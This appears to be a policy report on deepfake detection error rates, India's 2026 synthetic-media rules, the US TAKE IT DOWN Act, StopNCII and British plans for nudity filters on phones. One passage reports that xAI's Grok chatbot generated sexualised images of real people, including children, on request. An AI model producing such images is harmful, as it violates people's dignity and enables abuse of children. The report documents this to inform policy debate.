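Detectors do much worse on material from social media than on older academic tests. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published by Chandra and colleagues in 2025, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, taken from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of distinguishing real from fake, openly available detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

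The 2026 tests by Ding, Gushchin and their colleagues show that image detectors are still unreliable, especially on compressed files. Indian platforms receive many files that have been compressed and forwarded several times.

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 5% of them synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 89% of synthetic uploads and 89% of real ones. It would correctly flag 44,500 of the 50,000 synthetic uploads but also flag 104,500 of the 950,000 real ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

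The users' declarations don't reduce the number of mistakes. If some people honestly declare their synthetic posts, the platform can label those without a detector. It still has to check all the real posts, and there are now fewer hidden fakes among them:

| Share of synthetic posts that users declare | Correct flags among the rest | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
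| None | 44,500 | 104,500 | 30% |
| Half | 22,250 | 104,500 | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 4,450 | 104,500 | 4% |

In the last case, the platform would mislabel more than 23 real posts for every hidden fake it found. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.5%. The case for running a detector on everybody's posts is therefore weaker when users are more honest.

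Wrong labels can do harm. A platform has seven days to deal with an ordinary user complaint, so a reporter's genuine video of a riot could carry an AI label for the whole week in which people are deciding whether to believe it.

### Whether the rules reach private messages

The ministry's explanatory note to the 2025 draft limited the duties to "public-facing" content, according to Law School Policy Review (2025), and MediaNews4U reported the ministry's assurance that the draft did not apply to private or unpublished media. Neither the draft nor the final rules contain this limit, although Deepfake Watch's *India's deepfake rules collide with BJP's AI posts* (2025) places it in the text of the draft. The note isn't law, though a court might use it to interpret an unclear rule. The ministry's questions and answers have no legal force either, according to their own text.

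Whether the duty to verify covers messaging services depends on the wording of rule 4(1A), which applies to a large social media service that enables "displaying, uploading, or publishing any information on its computer resource". WhatsApp counts as a large social media service because it has far more than five million Indian users and the 2021 rules treat messaging services as a type of social media service. When someone sends a photograph on WhatsApp, the app uploads an encrypted copy to the company's servers, which a literal reading of "uploading" includes.

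Other parts of the text suggest a narrower meaning. Rule 4(1A) leaves out the words "transmitting" and "sharing", which appear alongside publishing elsewhere in the rules. The aim given in the official explanation is also to stop unlabelled material from being "published", and sending a photograph to a relative isn't publishing it. The duty to verify therefore probably doesn't cover private messages. Some doubt remains because critics pointed out the missing limit before the ministry finished the rules, and the ministry rewrote the definition and dropped the 10% label without adding an exception for private or encrypted messages.

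Rule 3(3) is a greater concern for messaging services. Besides requiring labels, it requires companies to use technical measures to stop users from making or spreading unlawful synthetic material. The draft rule dealt only with labels and applied to services that let people create or alter synthetic content. The final rule also applies to services that enable its "publication, transmission, sharing, or dissemination", which describes WhatsApp as well as image generators.

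Lawyers have mostly read the rule more narrowly. A summary by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), describes it as a ban on using a company's tools to generate prohibited content. Nanda's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) likewise treats a closely related clause as applying to companies that generate synthetic content. This reading is sensible, since a company can control its own generator much more easily than its users' conversations. But it gives little meaning to the words "transmission" and "sharing", which the ministry added.

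If rule 3(3) does cover encrypted messengers, they could obey it only by checking files on the sender's phone. The app would run a classifier on each video before encrypting it and refuse to send any that the classifier flagged as unlawful. This would be client-side scanning for much more than the known abuse images on Apple's list. A messenger could reply that the rule requires only "reasonable and appropriate" measures and that searching private conversations is neither. The rule does not explicitly require a company to weaken its encryption.

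Unnamed sources gave the Press Trust of India a milder account of the draft, published in Telangana Today as *Indian govt proposes tighter rules to tackle deepfakes, mandates AI content labelling* (2025). They said messaging platforms such as WhatsApp would have to prevent synthetic content from going viral once someone alerted them to it. An encrypted service can do some of this without scanning, because a person who reports a message can send the company a readable copy, and the company can then act against the sender's account.

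Large messaging services also face an older duty. Under Rule 4(2), from 2021, they must be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or the government orders it in connection with certain serious offences. The 2026 rules specify that this covers synthetic material. CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, saw this link as a new danger to encrypted communications. The change probably makes little difference, since the rule already covered information, which includes fake videos. The original duty is the larger threat to privacy. WhatsApp challenged it in court in 2021, arguing that it would have to keep a fingerprint of every message because it can't know in advance which one the authorities will ask about.

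### Blocking unlawful content

A company covered by rule 3(3) must try to prevent synthetic material that breaks any Indian law. The rule specifically includes:

- child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and anything obscene, vulgar or indecent;
- false documents and electronic records;
- material related to making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false portrayals of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

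Software can recognise some prohibited material from the content alone. But the ministry's examples include fabricated recordings of riots, attacks and election violence, and software can't determine from a video alone whether a riot took place. A company that runs an AI generator can assume that the events in its output are invented. A messaging service or social network would have to decide whether a video is synthetic and then whether the event it shows really happened.

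In a statement in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation warns that the ban on deceptive portrayals could catch satire, parody and political commentary. A clear label might make a satirical video less likely to deceive, but the rule has no explicit exemption for labelled satire. Nanda adds that automated tools handle context poorly, especially in a country with so many languages.

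The distinctions can be hard to draw, as a case from before the rules shows. In September 2025 the Assam branch of the BJP, India's ruling party, posted "Assam Without BJP", an AI-generated montage of Muslims "taking over" the state's airports and tea estates. Deepfake Watch reports that the video came down after the Supreme Court issued notices to the social network X and the party's account. The montage imagined a future and didn't claim that the events had happened, so under the new rules it might need only a label, unless it broke another law, such as one against inciting hatred. A platform would have to decide whether the ruling party's video had broken such a law.

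A less conspicuous amendment makes it compulsory for large platforms to search for material that the authorities have already banned. Rule 4(4) previously required them only to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as exact copies of anything they had removed after a court or government order. The amendment deletes "endeavour". The rule covers real material as well as synthetic.

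When the government orders a platform to remove a post, such as a protest video, the platform must also try to find every identical copy, without a separate order for each. This comes closer to the list of targets at the centre of client-side scanning than anything in the labelling duties. The search is limited to exact copies, so even a small crop might defeat it, and the 2021 rules require platforms to consider free speech and privacy when they use such tools. But the government can add targets by issuing orders, without changing any software.

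The rules also give platforms much less time to question those orders, cutting the deadline for obeying one from 36 hours to three. For complaints about nudity, sexual images and impersonation, the deadline fell from 24 hours to two. This helps someone whose fake nude picture is spreading, since most of the damage can happen within a day. The Internet Freedom Foundation objects that such deadlines rule out meaningful human review and push platforms to remove too much automatically.

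The ministry responds that platforms won't lose safe harbour merely because they remove material in compliance with the rules, even if they use automated tools. This addresses the companies' fear of liability but does nothing for users whose videos they wrongly remove. Nanda questions whether it even protects the companies. Under the Act itself, one condition of safe harbour is that a service must not select or modify the information it transmits, and a ministry's rules can't override an Act of Parliament.

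### Giving users' names to complainants

The rules require generators and other services under rule 3(3) to warn users about the possible consequences of misusing synthetic media. One is that the company may identify the user and disclose their name to the person who complained, if that person is a victim or is acting on a victim's behalf.

The Internet Freedom Foundation calls this "particularly troubling". It notes that the clause doesn't mention a court order or a criminal investigation, and warns that people could use it to harass or expose critics. Nanda agrees that the procedure includes no check by a judge or even an official. But a victim of a fake intimate image has a strong reason to want its creator's name, because she may be unable to sue or seek protection without it.

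The clause allows disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law", and the dispute is about what this phrase means. On one reading, a company may disclose a name only when some other law or a court requires it, so the clause adds almost nothing. On the other, a company should disclose a name unless another law forbids it, which creates a new way to unmask people. Vikaspedia, a government-run information portal, supports the first reading because it describes disclosure "where required under applicable law" and in line with due process. The ministry could remove the doubt by adding a court-order requirement to the rule.

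A neighbouring clause makes the problem worse by requiring companies to take "expeditious and appropriate action", which can include disclosure, when they learn of a violation involving synthetic material that is lawful but needs a label. The ministry may have meant unlawful material. But as written, someone who forgets to label an otherwise lawful video could face the same consequences as someone who makes a fake nude picture.

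Errors in detection would then do more harm. Suppose a woman anonymously posts a genuine video of a police officer beating a man, and the officer complains that it is a deepfake. A detector with an 11% false-positive rate would have about a one in nine chance of wrongly flagging the video. If the platform relied on that result and disclosed her name, the officer would learn who had posted it. Apple's plan would have sent reports to a child protection organisation after human review, not to someone with a grudge against the user.

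### Turning advisories into obligations

India's IT ministry (MeitY) writes its rules for platforms itself, under powers in the Information Technology Act, whereas the European Parliament could vote down an extension of message scanning. In March 2026, MeitY proposed a way to add detailed requirements without amending the rules each time. Its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, clarification or guideline that the ministry issued about their duties under the main part of the rules. Compliance would be part of due diligence, so a platform that ignored an advisory could lose safe harbour.

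The ministry described the proposals as "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty. The draft would also limit advisories by requiring each one to state its legal basis and whom it applies to, and to be consistent with the Act and the rules. An advisory therefore could not create a duty to report critics of the government without a basis in the Act or the rules.

The existing rules are worded so loosely, however, that an advisory could change a lot and still be consistent with them. The ministry could decide that "appropriate technical measures" means a particular detector, set to flag anything even slightly suspicious. It could also decide that "uploading" includes sending a photograph in an encrypted chat. The draft doesn't require it to consult anyone first or to publish the advisory.

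In March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. Companies could argue at the time that an advisory had no legal force, but the 2026 draft would make that much harder to argue.

The danger would be greatest during unrest. If protests broke out and the ministry advised platforms to hold back videos of police violence until they had ruled out AI, a platform that doubted the advice would risk its safe harbour by ignoring it. Many of the videos it held back would be real, and people would see them only after the protests were over.

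The same draft would widen the government's oversight of news. Amnesty International (2026) explains in a joint statement that the relevant provision currently applies only to publishers of news and of "online curated content". The draft would extend parts of this system to news and current affairs posted by users who are not publishers. The system includes emergency powers to block content. The draft would also let a government committee that mainly hears complaints consider any matter the ministry referred to it. A student who films a demonstration and posts the video could come under rules designed for news organisations, even if the video had nothing to do with AI.

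On 21 April, two months after the labelling rules took effect, the ministry added to these proposals a change on the clear labelling of synthetic content. It gave the public until 7 May to comment, according to Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules* (2026).

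## US and UK measures against fake intimate images

Labelling a fake nude as AI-generated does little for the woman it depicts, because people who know it is fake may still share it. The United States now requires platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks. The British government wants phones to stop children from taking, sending or seeing nude pictures. Both measures apply because of what a picture shows, whether or not AI made it.

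### Tools that undress people

A "nudification" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into one in which they appear naked. An image model replaces the clothes with generated skin that matches the pose and lighting, and leaves the face unchanged. Using the tool takes no skill, and the photograph might come from a school website.

At the end of 2025, X users began publicly asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in images. The technology news site Techdirt reports that Grok put people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed them. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear, so the number of nude images was smaller. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to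 make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC.

The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose from 13 to about 3,440 in 2025, according to *Großbritannien* (Bergmann, 2026), an article on a German Apple news site. Research by the Children's Commissioner for England found that the AI tools also frighten children who have not been targeted. The tools also let blackmailers threaten people without having a real nude picture.

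Some legislators have tried to ban nudification apps. Minnesota passed such a law, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it. Techdirt thinks people should shun the apps but calls the ban badly drafted and far too broad. Banning a tool doesn't require anyone to search people's photographs, but it does nothing about pictures already online or models that people run on their own computers.

### Removal within 48 hours

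The main American measure, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture of the individual. Publishing one carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child.

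Since 19 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert notes, platforms have also had duties to victims:

1. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request. It must say where the image is, state a good-faith belief that the person didn't consent, and give contact details.
2. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after receiving a valid request.
3. Within the same 48 hours, it makes "reasonable efforts" to identify and remove "any known identical copies".

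The duty covers real and fake images alike, so the platform has to judge whether a picture is intimate but doesn't need an AI-content detector. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier federal law. Under that definition the image must show nudity or sexual activity, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

The Act doesn't require platforms to search for images before someone complains, and the duty to find copies is narrow. That duty may cover only copies the platform already knows about, though it would hardly need to identify those, or it may cover every file identical to the one reported. A cryptographic hash would be enough to find identical files, but finding cropped copies would take a perceptual hash. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news service, the vagueness of "reasonable efforts" suggests that platforms should consider image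 hashing. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to block the same picture if someone uploads it again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, even against non-profit organisations. Newsroom America reported on 20 May, a day after the duties took effect, that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency was telling victims to report platforms that missed the deadline, in advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

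Platforms have an incentive to remove pictures, because they risk a penalty if they ignore a valid request but are safe from legal claims if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal. Its criminal offences involving adults exempt images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exemption. A woman who protests topless outside a parliament and later regrets it could ask platforms to remove the news photographs. People can also send false requests about pictures that aren't intimate at all, and a hurried moderator may grant them. Critics were not reassured when President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

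### Whether the Act covers encrypted messages

The Act applies to any website or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, including messages". It also covers services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly offer content they have selected themselves, such as film streaming services.

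The Act exempts email by name but has no exemption for private messaging or encryption, though Congress could have included messengers in the same list. Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital-rights groups therefore warned that it could cover encrypted messengers. The Foundation argued that a company that can't read its users' messages can't find a reported picture in them, and might abandon encryption to comply.

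Defenders of the Act can reply that victims may report only images "published" on a platform. Few people would call a photograph sent to one friend published, or a private chat a forum. Digital Policy Alert describes the duties as applying to platforms that make users' content publicly accessible, although the Act requires only that the service itself be open to the public. The FTC's summary describes a process of notice and removal, with no duty to monitor messages. This eases the concern about searches but leaves open whether a private messenger must accept removal requests.

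As with India's rules, an encrypted service could comply with many requests by acting on reports from people in the chat. It could also instruct the apps of everyone in that chat to delete the message. But finding copies in other chats would require every user's phone to compare pictures with the hash of the reported one, which would be client-side scanning. The Act probably doesn't require this, because services need only make reasonable efforts to remove known copies, and an encrypted service knows only about the copies people report. The Act could have removed the doubt with a sentence exempting end-to-end encrypted messages.

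### Hashes that victims make themselves

A victim who fears that someone will post a picture can act before it appears. StopNCII, a free service for adults, is run by the British online-safety charity SWGfL. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) It works in four steps:

1. The victim opens the service's website and selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
2. The device computes a hash of it. The picture itself stays on the device.
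3. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies, including Meta, TikTok and Reddit.
4. Each company compares pictures on its service with the list. If one matches, the company checks whether it breaks the rules and removes it if so.

Software runs on the victim's device but examines only the picture she chooses. This is close to the opposite of client-side scanning. Other people's pictures are checked only at the participating services they upload them to.

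StopNCII accepts fakes as well as real pictures, but the victim needs a copy of the image to make the hash. Someone whose fake is blocked can also generate another in seconds, with a different pose and therefore a different hash.

Because StopNCII never sees the pictures, it can't tell whether a hash comes from an intimate image. An official could submit the hash of a photograph that shows him taking a bribe. The main protection is the companies' own review, since a moderator who looks at the matched photograph can see that it isn't intimate. If a company removed every match automatically, people could use StopNCII to censor strangers' posts.

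Hashes also carry a privacy risk. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* showed that an attacker with a small budget can use generative AI to reconstruct an approximate picture from its perceptual hash. A leaked list of hashes could therefore expose the people it was meant to help. The paper recommends cryptographic matching to protect the hashes.

This matters for a British proposal to put such a list into law. SWGfL supports an official register of verified hashes that platforms and internet providers would have to use to block images. LBC reports that the House of Lords backed the idea by 192 votes to 155, though a vote in the Lords alone doesn't make law. SWGfL stresses that the register would hold only hashes, not images, but somebody would still have to see a picture to verify it, and the hashes would need protection. Because most websites encrypt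 their connections, an internet provider can block a whole site but not a single picture on it.

### The British plan for children's phones

The UK government's plan to put nudity detection on phones began in its strategy on violence against women and girls, published in December 2025, according to Today's Family Lawyer. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to act voluntarily or face legislation. The UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* says the changes should reach phones and tablets already in use as well as new ones.

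Ministers found the companies' offers inadequate. On 8 September the minister responsible, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring protections on devices (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). The government also wants apps that children use to stop them from seeing or sharing nudity. It will reconsider whether it needs a law if the companies solve the problem first. The plan is not yet binding, but companies are changing their products because of the threat of a law.

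The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles. Phones must make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, in any app or with the camera. The filter that does this must be on by default. Only adults who prove their age should be able to turn it off. The law would aim to protect children, but it would also put the filter on every adult's phone until they proved their age.

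Child-protection groups strongly support the plan. Much abuse material starts with someone persuading or blackmailing a child into using the camera, and a block could prevent the picture from existing. Nandy told MPs that children had generated 91% of "these images" themselves. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record of the debate, marks a correction at that passage. According to her department, the figure is the share of online abuse reports in 2024 that contained such material, not the share of images. It is still good evidence that many cases involve a child's own camera. The National Crime Agency also thinks that restrictions on devices could prevent some of the most serious abuse.

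AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) objects that Apple's tools are already robust. The UK government answers that, as of June, Apple's nudity detection didn't cover the camera, web searches or other companies' messaging apps.

A separate campaign would extend scanning to adults. In March 2026 Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, proposed that phones and tablets supplied in Britain include software to block people from viewing, making or livestreaming child abuse images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). By November the Lords had rejected similar amendments from him, and he and the Labour MP Jess Phillips were leading a cross-party group with the same aim. Bergmann reports that they want the filter on everyone's phone, with a compulsory update for phones already sold, and that it would also cover AI-generated images.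 On 1 December Nandy confirmed that the government was considering such a requirement (Lynch, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*, 2026).

### Warnings, blocks and reports

In all filters of this kind, the phone runs a classifier on a picture that its camera is capturing or that an app has decrypted, then compares the score with a threshold. Someone other than the user has trained the classifier and set the threshold. This is client-side scanning even if the phone only blurs the picture, but the risks depend on what the phone does with the result.

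| Design | What the phone does | Can the user go ahead? | Who learns of the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Blurs the picture and explains why | Yes | Only the user |
| Block | Refuses to take, send or show it | No, unless an adult unlocks the phone | Only the user |
| Report | Sends a notice or a copy | Depends on the design | A parent, a company or the police |

Apple's Communication Safety began as a warning for children who received nude pictures in the Messages app. The phone blurred the picture, explained the risk and offered ways to get help, but the child could still choose to look. Google Messages has a similar feature that blurs pictures that seem to contain nudity and prompts users to reconsider before they send one. Both features detect nudity with a classifier that runs on the phone, and neither sends the picture to the company. Adults can choose whether to use these warnings.

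Apple has since moved towards blocking. Nandy says it prevents children from receiving or sharing nude pictures through iMessage and FaceTime, but Bergmann says the feature still blurs pictures and notes that iOS 27 turns it on automatically for every under-18's account. HarmBlock, software from the British company SafeToNet, is stricter. It covers the whole phone, including live video, and stops the camera from recording nude images if it detects a child. The company calls it tamperproof and says that no data enters or leaves the application.

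When a phone reports what a user views or sends, it gives whoever receives the report power over that user. Apple's original 2021 design for Communication Safety would have alerted parents if a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent a nude picture. Critics pointed out that some parents are abusive, and that an alert could reveal a child's sexuality to them. Apple dropped the alerts before it released the feature. It later gave children in Australia a button for reporting a nude picture to Apple, along with the messages around it. The phone sends that report only if the child chooses to, so a child who wants help can get it without phones automatically reporting everyone else.

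Automatic reports can also harm the children they are meant to protect. A 15-year-old who sends a nude selfie may be breaking the law on child abuse images. Barnardo's, a children's charity that welcomes the British plan, wants any system to support children who share pictures rather than criminalise them. Blocking an image without telling anyone fits that aim better than reporting it to the police.

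### Pictures that a filter gets wrong

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them as abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. If his phone had shown him a warning instead, he could have read it and still sent the pictures to the doctor.

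A block would cause a different problem. An adult who has passed an age check could still photograph a child's rash, but a 16-year-old couldn't send a clinic a picture of a worrying lump. The published principles contain no exception for medicine, art or education, so a student might also be unable to open a page of Renaissance paintings on her phone. In these cases the filter would have recognised nudity correctly, but the rule would be too broad. A more accurate classifier can't fix that, though a medical app that sends pictures only to a clinic could.

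Errors will also be common. If a teenager's phone displays 300 pictures a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the teenager will lose three harmless pictures a day. That is annoying, but far less serious than a police inquiry.

The proposal for adults' phones poses a much harder classification problem. A filter for children can block all nudity, but one that detects child abuse on an adult's phone has to allow lawful pornography, so it must estimate people's ages from their appearance. Images of child abuse are also rare. Suppose that 50 million phones each display 200 pictures a day, and that 1 picture in 100 million shows child abuse. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks one in a million of the others would block 90 images of abuse a day and about 10,000 other pictures. A real classifier would probably do much worse. Bergmann notes that the campaigners haven't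 explained how accurate the filter must be or how people could challenge its mistakes.

### What an age check reveals

Under the British plan, adults have to prove their age if they want a phone that works normally. The government says companies must not threaten privacy or collect any data. The filter itself nearly meets that requirement, but the age check can't fully meet it, because somebody has to examine a document, a bank card or a face.

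A careful design would check the owner's age once, delete the evidence and store on the phone only the fact that the owner is over 18. Keeping the evidence would create a collection of identity documents that thieves could steal. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. Adults who have no suitable documents, or don't want to hand them over, would still have the phone's restrictions for children.

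A teenager could get around the filter by borrowing an older brother's unlocked phone or using a laptop, which the plan for phones and tablets doesn't cover. A blackmailer could tell a child to do the same. But many children won't have a second device available, so the block could still prevent a lot of harm.

It would do much less about fake pictures of adults. A nudification tool starts from a clothed photograph, which a camera filter for nudity would not block. A filter on a 14-year-old's phone might block the resulting image from being displayed, but a man who has proved his age could still use the tool to make a fake nude of a colleague. She would have to rely on removal laws and services like StopNCII.

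### Adding a report or a new target

In *BBC* (2026), a statement, the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch calls the proposed filter for everyone's phones "experimental AI spyware". "Spyware" is a poor description of software that blurs a picture without reporting it to anyone, but it would become accurate if the software started sending reports.

That change would be easy, because a blocking law would already have done the difficult part of building a scanner, which is putting a classifier where it can check every picture. A company could then change the target by installing a different model, or report matches by adding a little code. Outside researchers could watch a phone's network traffic for unexpected reports, and the operating system could block the classifier's internet access. These safeguards would make a secret change harder, but the company that controls the operating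 system could remove that block in an update.

In Britain, the government was already considering a second target on adults' phones less than a year after it announced a plan about children and nudity. Campaigners have openly proposed this, and Parliament may refuse. Parallel Parliament quotes a similar argument from the debate on the hash register, that because compulsory systems exist for child abuse images, adult victims of intimate image abuse deserve the same. A promise to stop at the first target is hard to keep because each extension has a sympathetic purpose.

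The British government can also make some demands of technology companies in secret. Early in 2025, newspapers reported that it had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, under a law that forbids companies to disclose such orders. Apple stopped offering that encryption to new British customers instead of building a backdoor. Nobody has tested whether the same power could force a company to add reporting to a nudity filter. If Parliament requires a filter, it could settle the question by banning automatic reports in the same law.
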